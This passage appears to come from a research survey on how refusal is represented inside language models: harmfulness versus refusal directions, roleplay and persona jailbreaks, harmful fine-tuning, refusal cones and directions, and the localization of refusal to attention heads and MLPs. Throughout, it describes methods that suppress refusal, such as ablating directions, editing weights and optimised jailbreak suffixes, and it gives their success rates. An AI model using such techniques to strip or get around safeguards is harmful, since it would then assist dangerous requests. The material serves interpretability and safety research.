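The harmfulness and refusal signals are also more separate in some layers than in others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. They also found that the directions separate at some depth in five model families, and in Llama and Qwen models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. This complicates Zhao and colleagues' account, because their steering worked best in the middle layers, close to where Chua and colleagues found the two directions most alike.

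### What jailbreaks and fine-tuning change

Researchers can use the two signals to test whether a jailbreak stops the model from recognising that a request is harmful or from refusing it. Zhao and colleagues averaged the score s(h) over all layers, which gave each prompt one harmfulness score and one refusal score. They tested three kinds of jailbreak: optimised strings of near-nonsense, templates that wrap the request in fixed text, such as a persona, and persuasive rewording. The strings and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score stayed high for some of the prompts. Persuasive rewording, unlike the other two, sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero too.

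Chua and colleagues found a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using other attacks. The table compares the signals just before the reply with those for ordinary harmful requests.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Stays | Falls |
| Rewriting the request's meaning | Falls | Stays |
| Disguising the request as code | Falls | Falls |

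Both studies found that a persona leaves the harm detectable inside the model and that rewording can hide it. In the middle row, jailbreaks succeeded even though the refusal signal was active. This is hard to reconcile with a simple chain in which a representation of harm raises the refusal signal, which then produces the refusal. Perhaps the model had already decided to comply before the late layer that Chua and colleagues plotted, or perhaps models can comply despite a strong refusal signal.

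Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. With persona framing and rewriting, the harmfulness signal in these tokens was about as strong as in other harmful answers, so the model represented its own text as harmful but kept writing it. For requests disguised as code, the signal was weaker even during the reply.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, provide the most carefully controlled measurements. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammatical form and requested output, so their measurements were less likely to reflect incidental differences such as final punctuation. They then put both versions in four roleplay framings. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 41.0–99.4%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 0–10.4% when averaged over the framings.

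To see what the framing did internally, they took the average difference between harmful and harmless activations without the framing, r, and with it, δ, and calculated

retained contrast = (δ·r) / (r·r)

The retained fraction is 1 if the framing leaves the contrast unchanged and 0 if nothing remains along the original direction. In late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, when roleplay overturned a refusal, the models retained 0.75–0.80 of the contrast across the tokens of the request, but only 0.09–0.14 at the tokens that introduce the reply. When the models refused despite the roleplay, they retained 0.26–0.30 at those later tokens. Most of the contrast was therefore lost at those tokens even when the models still refused, and the amount that remained differed by a fairly small margin between the two outcomes.

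For Llama and Qwen, the prompts without roleplay also included a short system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, so the framing was not the only difference. Gemma's prompts had no such message in either condition, and its figures were similar, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 where the reply begins.

Putting the lost contrast back at the start of the reply restored refusal, and in the best settings it did so for every request. That figure is optimistic, because Chowdhury and colleagues computed the correction from the same requests they tested it on. They also tested related edits, computed from separate requests, that reversed the average effect of one part of the framing, such as the scenario. These edits also reduced harmful answers, but the scenario edit raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. It seems to have made the models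 refuse more in general instead of restoring the link between refusal and harm.

Harmful fine-tuning works differently from a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model then also accepted harmful requests it had not seen in training, but its harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed, so they propose using this score to detect dangerous requests.

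More surprisingly, the refusal direction also survived. At the last post-instruction token, the researchers took the average activation for harmful requests that the model now accepted and subtracted the average for accepted harmless requests. Adding this difference to the activations for harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, though the rates fell slightly with more fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently left both signals mostly in place but weakened their effect on the reply. The result also implies that the last post-instruction token represents more than the final decision, since the model accepted both sets of requests and a signal for refusal alone should have differed little between them.

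### What the decision depends on

Language models can also judge whether conduct in a story is right or wrong, and refusal could depend on that knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether it does, mainly in OLMo-3 7B, whose developer has released copies from many stages of training.

To find the model's moral knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson first computed three directions by difference-in-means between moral and neutral texts, taken from short stories, fables and everyday statements. All combinations of these directions make up the moral subspace. It formed early, with a cosine similarity to the final version of 0.869 after 1,000 steps of pretraining and 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then turned it by about 40 degrees, and later training did not turn it further.

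Post-training must have built most of the refusal direction. In the pretrained model, the difference between harmful and harmless requests gives a possible precursor, but its cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction is only 0.155. The resemblance is weak but real, since 95% of random directions with a realistic spread had a similarity below 0.070. Measurement noise does not explain the low similarity, because estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The similarity also did not grow over the last part of pretraining. Arditi and colleagues found that pretrained models already separate harmful from harmless prompts along the directions of their chat versions. The two results are compatible because a small overlap can be enough to separate two sets of prompts if activations otherwise vary little along the direction.

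The place where the model decides is also unusually cramped. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal axis. If activations vary equally along k axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. At the token where the template hands over to the reply, it was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS 20B. In OLMo-3 it was above 40 at tokens in the body of the text.

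In so few dimensions, unrelated directions overlap a good deal by chance. Moral directions did no better than random ones at this token, so a weak overlap between refusal and moral content there would prove nothing. Reblitz-Richardson could still compare the refusal direction with one that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments, since both come from the same token. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama, well below the chance levels of 0.41 and 0.51. The result was much less clear in Qwen, where the similarity was 0.32 and the chance level was 0.42.

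Directions that point different ways can still depend on the same information, so Reblitz-Richardson turned to patching in OLMo-3. The test used pairs of closely matched requests, along the lines of one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly. Patching activations from one request into the other shifted both the refusal signal and the moral-judgment signal. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the patch but let through only the part of the difference that lay along the k main directions separating moral from neutral text, and calculated

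R(k) = shift with k moral directions / shift with the full patch

| Moral directions let through (k) | R(k) for moral judgment | R(k) for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Random directions had almost no effect on either signal. As the patch let through more moral content, the judgment signal kept responding, but the refusal signal levelled off after three directions, close to the 0.33 that the harmfulness direction achieved alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and makes little use of the model's wider moral knowledge.

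The levelling-off is fairly well supported, but the contrast with moral judgment is less certain. The refusal column pools 42 pairs of requests, and settling the matter would take about 140. The one confidence interval that Reblitz-Richardson calculated for the difference between the two signals runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The test also measured changes in internal signals, not in replies. If the harmfulness direction reproduces only a third of the full effect on refusal, something that the test did not identify accounts for most of the rest. The result therefore does not support the claim that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm alone.

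An ablation experiment on the same model suggests that moral judgment may matter a little after all. Removing the moral-judgment direction from the output of one layer made OLMo-3 refuse 12 of 100 harmful requests that it had previously answered, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the refusal direction in the same way made it refuse 33 requests that it had answered and answer 17 that it had refused. The 12 extra refusals are difficult to interpret when removing even the refusal direction has such mixed effects.

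### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The patching evidence that refusal depends mainly on harm comes only from OLMo-3. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal seems to depend on moral content quite broadly. At layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on moral judgment, while the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. The size of the contrast between the two models varies with the layer, however. At layer 12, the corresponding figures for OLMo-3 were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, much closer together than in the main test at layer 16.

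Ablation results fit the idea that refusal and moral judgment are more entangled in Llama than in OLMo-3 and Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson edited each model's weights to remove the refusal direction. Refusals of harmful requests fell to zero in OLMo-3 and Qwen, with little effect on moral judgment. In Llama, refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5%, and accuracy on a set of moral questions dropped from 75% to 60.4%. Removing random directions left that accuracy at about 75%. The decision to refuse may also come earlier in Llama. Patching out harmful content lowered Llama's refusal signal at layers 8 to 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16, where the same patch still lowered the signal in OLMo-3.

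Qwen2.5 7B falls in between. The moral directions reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, against 0.38 for the harmfulness direction alone, so refusal probably depends on more than harm. But the test used only 19 pairs, too few to tell whether refusal lags behind moral judgment as it appears to in OLMo-3.

For GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, Reblitz-Richardson reports correlations but no patching test. During the reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harmfulness direction and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm. Before the reasoning began, the similarity with harmfulness was 0.977, but the two directions at that point came from overlapping sets of prompts, so they were almost bound to be similar.

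Argument could also change whether GPT-OSS refused. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that harmless requests were dangerous, the model refused all seven tested. Given reasoning in the other direction, it complied with 6 of 10 requests that it normally refused, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat. The refusal signal shifted towards compliance as the supplied argument grew stronger, but about one in five random directions shifted just as far. The evidence that argument can reverse these refusals therefore comes only from the replies.

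## One direction or many

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al.) showed that removing one direction stops most refusals in 13 chat models. It didn't rule out other directions with the same effect, and researchers have since found many. Whether this contradicts the original claim depends on what "single" means. It may mean only that changing one direction is enough to control refusal. It may mean that a model represents refusal along only one direction, so every sound method of finding it should give roughly the same vector. Or it may mean that all refusals have one internal cause, whatever the request. The original experiments are direct evidence only for the claim about control.

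### Searching by gradient descent

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They searched by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, rather than by subtracting averages. Starting from a random vector, they repeatedly calculated how a small change to each number in it would affect a measure of success, then adjusted all the numbers slightly to improve that measure. They kept the model's weights fixed.

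The vector had to have two properties to count as a success. The first is monotonic scaling, which means that adding more of the vector to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting more makes it less likely. The second is surgical ablation, which means that removing the vector's component makes the model answer harmful requests it previously refused, without changing its replies to harmless ones. Difference-in-means isn't designed to produce either property, so researchers have to filter its candidate vectors. In Qwen2.5 7B, only one candidate from all the layers and tokens both induced refusal and left replies to harmless requests mostly unchanged.

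The optimised directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means ones. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the optimised direction gave an attack success rate of 80.3%, compared with 79.7% for the difference-in-means direction. But the optimised directions lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Qwen2.5 14B scored 70.8 without intervention, 63.3 after ablation of the difference-in-means direction and 67.9 after ablation of the optimised one. Across the seven models, the loss was 40% smaller on average. Arditi and colleagues had also seen TruthfulQA scores fall, and part of that loss now seems to come from using difference-in-means rather than from suppressing refusal.

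### Refusal cones

An optimised vector might still be the old direction with some of the noise removed. To see how much room there was for different ones, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions of refusal directions. They describe such a region by N unit vectors at right angles to one another, b₁ to b_N, and define the refusal cone as

all vectors λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N with every λ ≥ 0, except the zero vector

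Every direction in the cone must have both refusal properties. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between the positive axes. It contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The λs can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction makes refusal less likely, so positive and negative parts could cancel out.

The researchers drew 256 random directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions suppressed refusal poorly. Because this decline was gradual, five is not a count of refusal mechanisms. The decline began sooner in smaller models, and in Gemma 2 2B, results became clearly worse beyond four dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models can accommodate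 higher-dimensional cones because their activations contain more numbers, with 5,120 in Qwen2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

A cone does not prove that a model has several refusal signals, either. Suppose that refusal depended on one signal of strength s, pointing along the exact middle of the cone, and that the activation held nothing else in that region. Each of the vectors b₁ to b_N would overlap with the signal, and ablating one of them would leave a strength of

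s(1 − 1/N)

Half the signal would be lost in a two-dimensional cone, which might well be enough to prevent a refusal, but only a fifth would be lost in a five-dimensional one. A single signal could therefore easily explain a small cone, but it could explain a large one only if refusal needed nearly all of the signal. A single signal would also explain why the edges of the cones tended to stop working first, since the edges overlap least with the middle.

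An experiment on Gemma 2 2B gives some evidence that the directions in a cone have different effects. For each harmful request, the researchers tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. With few attempts, this produced more harmful answers than using a single direction for the same number of attempts with some randomness in the reply's wording. With many attempts, the randomness mattered more than the choice of direction.

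### Perpendicular directions can still interact

The vectors that define a cone are perpendicular, so ablating one leaves the activation's strength along the others unchanged at the point of ablation. But the next layer computes its output from the altered activation, and that output may contain less of the other directions than it would have without the ablation.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether ablating one refusal direction weakens another, even when the two are perpendicular. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful requests and measured the other's cosine similarity with the last token's activation in every layer. Each ablation weakened the other direction in later layers. Removing a perpendicular direction may therefore suppress refusal only because it weakens the original signal.

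They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, in every layer under study,

cos(h, λ) = cos(h with μ ablated, λ)
cos(h, μ) = cos(h with λ ablated, μ)

where h is the activation in that layer, and the ablation also applies in all earlier layers. In other words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere downstream. The researchers added a penalty for breaking this rule to their search. They looked for a refusal direction independent of the difference-in-means one, then for another independent of both, and so on.

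The search found several directions, and ablating each one suppressed refusal more than ablating random vectors did. Directions found later in the search were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, however, ablating them together suppressed refusal more with each direction added, and combinations of four or more worked better than the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. If the new directions all captured the same signal, ablating a second or third should have added little, so the gain from combining them is the best evidence in the study that refusal has more than one mechanism.

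It is less clear how separate the mechanisms are. The researchers used the difference-in-means direction to produce target replies, then trained every direction towards those same replies. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also enforced independence only over the first 90% of the layers, so separate signals could still feed into a common one near the output.

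Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether prompts could affect the first independent direction, since studying a direction that only an experimenter could manipulate would reveal little about ordinary refusals. They added text to the end of harmful requests, optimised both to lower the signal along this direction and to make the model comply. The signal fell, so prompts can evidently affect it. The text succeeded as a jailbreak 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. Because the text was also optimised for compliance, the test doesn't show that lowering the signal caused the jailbreaks.

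### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of these searches used harmful requests. Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six kinds involve safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two involve requests beyond the model's abilities, such as treating it as a person with a body. Two involve requests too incomplete or indeterminate to answer, and the last is over-refusal.

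In Gemma, directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions from separate samples of the same kind of refusal had similarities of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences. The safety and policy directions were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

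Two kinds of refusal could have a similarity of 0.5, though, with nothing in common except that both differ from the harmless prompts. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average over harmless prompts drawn from a shared pool. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and the average for harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The lines from the harmless corner to the other two then meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. The effects of changing the directions are better evidence.

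Joad and colleagues steered the models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of each kind. Strong steering along almost any of the 11 directions pushed both refusal rates towards 100%. In Gemma, the rate ended up between 92% and 100% for harmful prompts and between 93% and 100% for harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act like a single control knob, with much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

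Once a model refuses nearly everything, different directions almost inevitably give near-identical results. At a lower strength in Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as human and the direction from over-refusals both gave 95% refusal, but over-refusal was 38% with the first and 65% with the second. One direction was an exception even at full strength. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left refusal at 50% and over-refusal at 47%, about where they started.

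The choice of direction more obviously affected the reasons the models gave. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for human-like requests, all its refusals of 25 harmful prompts cited its own limitations. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a steered model answered that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. Steering along a safety direction instead made every refusal cite harm, illegality or ethics. The effect was weaker in Llama, where even the direction for human-like requests produced safety reasons more often than any other kind.

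### A shared core

Ablation separates the 11 kinds of refusal more clearly than steering does. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds nearly disappeared, but the models still refused about 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. The unmodified models had refused all of these requests, so ablation also eliminated at least half of the non-safety refusals. Those refusals therefore depend only partly on the safety direction.

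The researchers then pooled refused prompts from all 11 categories and measured how many the model stopped refusing after each ablation. They also tested a mixed direction, computed from prompts drawn evenly from all the categories.

| Model | General safety direction | Range over the 11 separate directions | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12.5% | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
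| Gemma-2-9B | 1.8% | 0.0–14.1% | 81.1% |

One direction can thus suppress most refusals of every kind if it comes from a broad enough mixture. However, the mixed direction may also have benefited from its harmless prompts, which the researchers had selected in a different way. The 1.8% for Gemma is also hard to reconcile with the other test, where safety refusals nearly disappeared, because about 65% of the pooled prompts concerned safety or policy. How far a direction transfers evidently depends heavily on the prompts used to find it and the prompts used to test it.

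The 11 category directions may largely be different mixtures of the same SAE features. At three layers of Gemma, Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each category. Between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. Other features appeared in only one or a few lists, and some of these matched a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. Combinations of high-ranking features also reproduced the category directions well, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

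The size of the core depends on the cut-off, and features near the bottom of such long lists may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The researchers needed only ten features per category for steering. Adding these raised both refusal and over-refusal, much as the ordinary directions had, while random features had a weaker and less regular effect. A shared feature may also lack a single meaning. An automatic labelling procedure described one feature as concerning harmful public communications when given examples from all the datasets, but as concerning unsupported file types when given only requests involving such files.

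### Lack of knowledge and safety

Models also refuse when they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask how to find a fictional person's phone number, which the model cannot know, and another how to find a real person's private number. The other two prompts are controls, minimally edited versions of the first two that the model should answer. The researchers studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that they had further trained on both kinds of refusal.

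They computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of refusal, using the matching controls. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. This is well above what three equally spaced averages would give, and the close matching makes topic or wording a less likely explanation for the similarity.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, which lies midway between the two, and a remainder specific to one kind of refusal. The common part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the remainder 0.32–0.39. These figures sound like further evidence of a large shared component, but they follow directly from the cosine similarity c:

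common part = √((1 + c)/2)
specific part = √((1 − c)/2)

Even for two perpendicular directions, the common part would be 0.71.

Probes give independent evidence, and they show that the overlap is lopsided. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, about the same as its accuracy on safety prompts. A probe trained on knowledge prompts classified 95–96% of those correctly but only 58–63% of the safety prompts (chance is 50%). Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The knowledge probe may also have picked up an easier cue, such as an unfamiliar name, that doesn't help with safety prompts. Both could be true, because a probe that can use an easy cue gains little from using the shared signal.

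Son and colleagues propose that refusal happens in two steps, which they call "commit-then-specify". The model first commits to refusing through the shared component, and its last layers then add the reason. When they checked which words each final-layer direction made more likely, the shared direction favoured words like "sorry" and "regret". The direction for the difference between the two kinds of refusal separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Steering along the part of each direction specific to one kind of refusal shifted the reasons in the replies towards uncertainty or safety.

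This fits the findings of Joad and colleagues, who also found a shared part that affects whether a model refuses and specialised parts that affect how. The evidence for the order of the two steps is weaker. The specific signals grew in the final layers, but Son and colleagues did not scale them for the size of the activations, which often increases with depth. They also kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results may not extend to borderline requests.

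### One control, one representation or one cause

Steering can work with a less accurate direction than ablation needs. Suppose that refusal depends on the strength of the signal along a direction t, and that an experimenter uses another direction r, whose cosine similarity with t is c. Adding αr raises the strength along t by αc, so if c is 0.5, doubling α fully makes up for the mismatch. Ablation has no coefficient to increase. If the signal lies entirely along t, removing r leaves a fraction 1 − c² of its strength along t, or 75% when c is 0.5. This could explain why Joad and colleagues found that steering along almost any direction raised refusals of every kind, while ablating most directions left other kinds of refusal in place. It also means that successful steering is weak evidence that an experimenter has found the right direction.

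Removing more directions does not necessarily give more control. *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) compared difference-in-means with iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in five open chat models. INLP trains a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats the process on what is left. This produces a set of directions that all carry some information about the difference. Removing the whole set suppressed refusal less than ablating the single difference-in-means direction. Reversing the activations along the set, so that harmful ones moved to the harmless side, worked about as well as that ablation.

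The likely reason is that removal left the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while reversal moved them into the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a model may represent the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. Marshall and colleagues similarly found that setting the refusal signal to zero was not the same as setting it to its harmless level. Reversing only the first few INLP directions kept most of the effect and hardly changed the model's predictions of ordinary text. Many directions can therefore be used to detect whether a request is harmful, but reversing a few is enough to change how the model responds.

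Whether refusal has one main representation seems to depend on the model family. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) measured how alignment training changes a model's activations, subtracted the change common to safety and control prompts, and compared the dominant axis of what remained with the difference-in-means refusal direction. Averaged over layers, the cosine similarity was 0.86 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen's best layer reached 0.80. In Gemma and Llama, the refusal direction therefore comes close to being the main thing that training changed specifically for safety prompts, while in Qwen it is one important part of what changed. Without the subtraction, no similarity exceeded 0.39, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the direction was unimportant in all three models.

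Very different directions can also have the same effect on a reply. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied refusals for lack of knowledge in Qwen3-1.7B, which usually begins them with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei found one direction with a probe, took a second from an SAE feature and optimised a third to make that opening more likely. The three were between 50 and 81 degrees apart, yet a moderate push along any of them made the model begin with a refusal-like phrase on most of the questions it had previously answered wrongly. The probe direction was better than the other two at telling refusals from wrong answers, but it needed a larger push to change the reply.

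Only about a third of the new openings led to actual refusals. In the rest, the model still answered. When Kazei forced the opening words without changing the activations, about a third of the replies again became refusals. All three directions thus seem to work through the first word of the reply, which alone could explain why they have the same effect. The test used 30 wrong answers, so small differences between the directions could have gone unnoticed. In this model, at least, a shared effect is no reason to think that the directions represent the same thing.

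The idea that refusal has a single cause has the least support. An unknown name and a dangerous request can both lead to a refusal, and the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found suggest that several mechanisms can produce refusal even when all the requests are harmful. Zhong (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argues that a model computes refusal before the late layers that express it, and that treating refusal as one isolated direction misses its dependence on the persona the model has adopted. One direction may still give good control if the effects of these causes converge before the reply begins, but a direction found with one persona or kind of request may work less well with another.

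## Where in the network the decision is made

Where a model seems to decide to refuse depends partly on the method used to find the decision. A probe may read the refusal signal best at one layer while changing the signal has the most effect at another, because later layers may not use everything that an earlier one holds. Moving weights between models can point to a third place, where training stored the behaviour. A late layer may also only put into words a decision that earlier layers have made.

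### Attention heads and neurons

Early studies looked for a small set of parts responsible for safety. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes two from 2024. One pruned weights and found that those critical to safety made up about 3% of the model, and the other pruned layers and identified a group of "safety layers". *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites narrower findings from 2025 and 2026 that 50 attention heads mediate safety in Llama models, that as few as 5% of neurons (units of an MLP) have over 90% of the causal effect, and that a single neuron can be enough to get past a model's safeguards.

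These figures need not conflict. If information about harm passes through certain heads and then certain neurons, interrupting either stage could prevent the refusal. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for such a chain in six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a model. In some heads, which they called detection heads, the final token attended much more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. They also identified the heads and neurons whose output during a refusal points most strongly along the refusal direction, and called them refusal heads and safety neurons.

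To test the chain, Chu and colleagues copied only the detection heads' output from the harmless run into the harmful one. In five of the models, this closed 20–35% of the gap between the two runs in the refusal heads' contribution to the refusal signal. Copying in the opposite direction closed 39–71%. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18%. So the chain exists in most of these models, but much of the information about harm reaches the refusal heads some other way. When they amplified the parts they had found, all six models resisted more jailbreaks, but five also refused more harmless requests that sound risky.

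Single heads seem to matter much less than groups do. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the most effective single-head patches each reversed 3 of 49 over-refusals, and no patch reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), Kwon removed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and refusals never fell. Removing all the attention in one middle layer also made no difference, while removing it from every layer made the output gibberish. A set of 50 heads could still be important if the others make up for the loss of any one. Kwon did not test individual neurons.

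Some attention heads may make refusal less likely. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small set of these in models that reason before answering. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which also studied reasoning models, found that the heads that most strongly promoted refusal were concentrated in the lower layers.

### Moving weights between models

Zong and colleagues tested which weights carry refusal from one model to another. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same architecture, but only one had received the safety training under study. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model, replacing the originals, and read the hybrid's replies by hand to see whether it refused. They tested each hybrid on three sets of up to 30 harmful prompts, all of which the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart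 answered. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 on each set.

| Weights replaced | Qwen-based pair | Llama-based pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 only | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |

Replacing MLP weights transferred more refusal than replacing attention weights in all six comparisons. In a larger check on 100 new prompts with the Qwen-based pair, the MLP hybrid refused 61 and the attention hybrid refused 8. MLPs hold several times as many weights as attention does in these models, so part of the gap may come from replacing more of the network. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts in the larger check, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

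The evidence for layers 8–11 is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added the blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that produced the most refusals. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, but in two of them other blocks produced just as many refusals, and a tie-break based on other safe answers decided the order. In the Llama-based pair, no single block produced more than 2 refusals. On the 100 new prompts, layers 8–11 alone produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 from layers 20–23 and 61 from all the MLPs together.

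Larger transplants make it even harder to say where the decision is made. In the Qwen-based pair, replacing the second half of the network produced 44 refusals on the new prompts, while replacing the first half, which contains layers 8–11, produced 24. In the Llama-based pair, almost all of the effect came from replacing the first half.

The blocks also interact. In one search, refusals rose to 24 of 30 with six blocks in place, then fell to 19 when the seventh and last was added. A block may depend on signals that only its original neighbours supply, so a poor result for one block doesn't prove that the block is irrelevant. Zong and colleagues say their method shows where safety-relevant information is stored, but not how the model computes a refusal.

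### From reading harm to writing a refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied the computation itself. They compared 18 pre-trained models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their chat versions. Their measure was a refusal margin,

margin = log P(refusal words) − log P(compliance words)

where each P is the total probability of a set of words typical of refusing or of complying. They calculated it at every depth by sending the unfinished activation straight to the model's output step, skipping the layers in between. The change in the margin when an attention or MLP output joins the residual stream gives that output's push towards refusal. Subtracting the average push on harmless prompts from the average push on harmful ones leaves the part that responds to harm.

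In all 36 models, probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better using attention outputs than MLP outputs, especially in the early layers. In all 18 chat models, however, the MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did. Post-training did not systematically make harmful prompts easier for probes to distinguish, but it increased the MLPs' contribution to refusal in every pair of base and chat models and shifted it to later layers. In the median model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution before post-training and 64% after.

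The apparent conflict with the transplant results, in which layers 8–11 stood out, may arise because the margin registers a signal only once it affects the choice of words, which favours late layers. An MLP in the middle of the network might build a signal that later layers use to produce a refusal, without yet making "sorry" any more likely. Transplanting its weights could then have a large effect even though its measured contribution to the margin is small.

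Weng and colleagues also tested whether attention affects refusal through the late MLPs. They copied some attention outputs from a harmful prompt into the run on a harmless one, which raised refusals in Gemma 4 12B from 14 to 58 out of 100. When they also reset certain later MLPs to their original outputs, refusals fell to 16. On separate prompts, resetting MLPs removed 27% of the copied attention's effect on the margin in Llama-3.1-8B and about 80% in Qwen3-8B and Gemma. Resetting attention in the same layers removed at most 19%.

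However, the effect is spread across many MLPs. Resetting a random selection of later MLPs removed between 30% and 84% of it, depending on the model and the direction of copying. In Qwen3.5-9B, the copied attention outputs did not increase refusals.

The training method can also change which components affect refusal most. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three base models, each trained to refuse using three different methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest effect after ordinary supervised fine-tuning came from one attention head, which worked against refusal. After training on examples that included reasoning, the strongest effect came from the MLP in the last layer. After preference optimisation, the effect was spread across MLPs. In Gemma-2-9B, ordinary fine-tuning and preference optimisation both spread the effect fairly evenly over heads and MLPs. Findings about which components control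 refusal in one chat model may therefore be wrong for another with the same architecture.

In all these models, patching had the largest effect in late layers. This is weak evidence about where the decision is made, because patching the residual stream close to the output replaces much of the information that determines what the model writes next.

### Readable early, causal later

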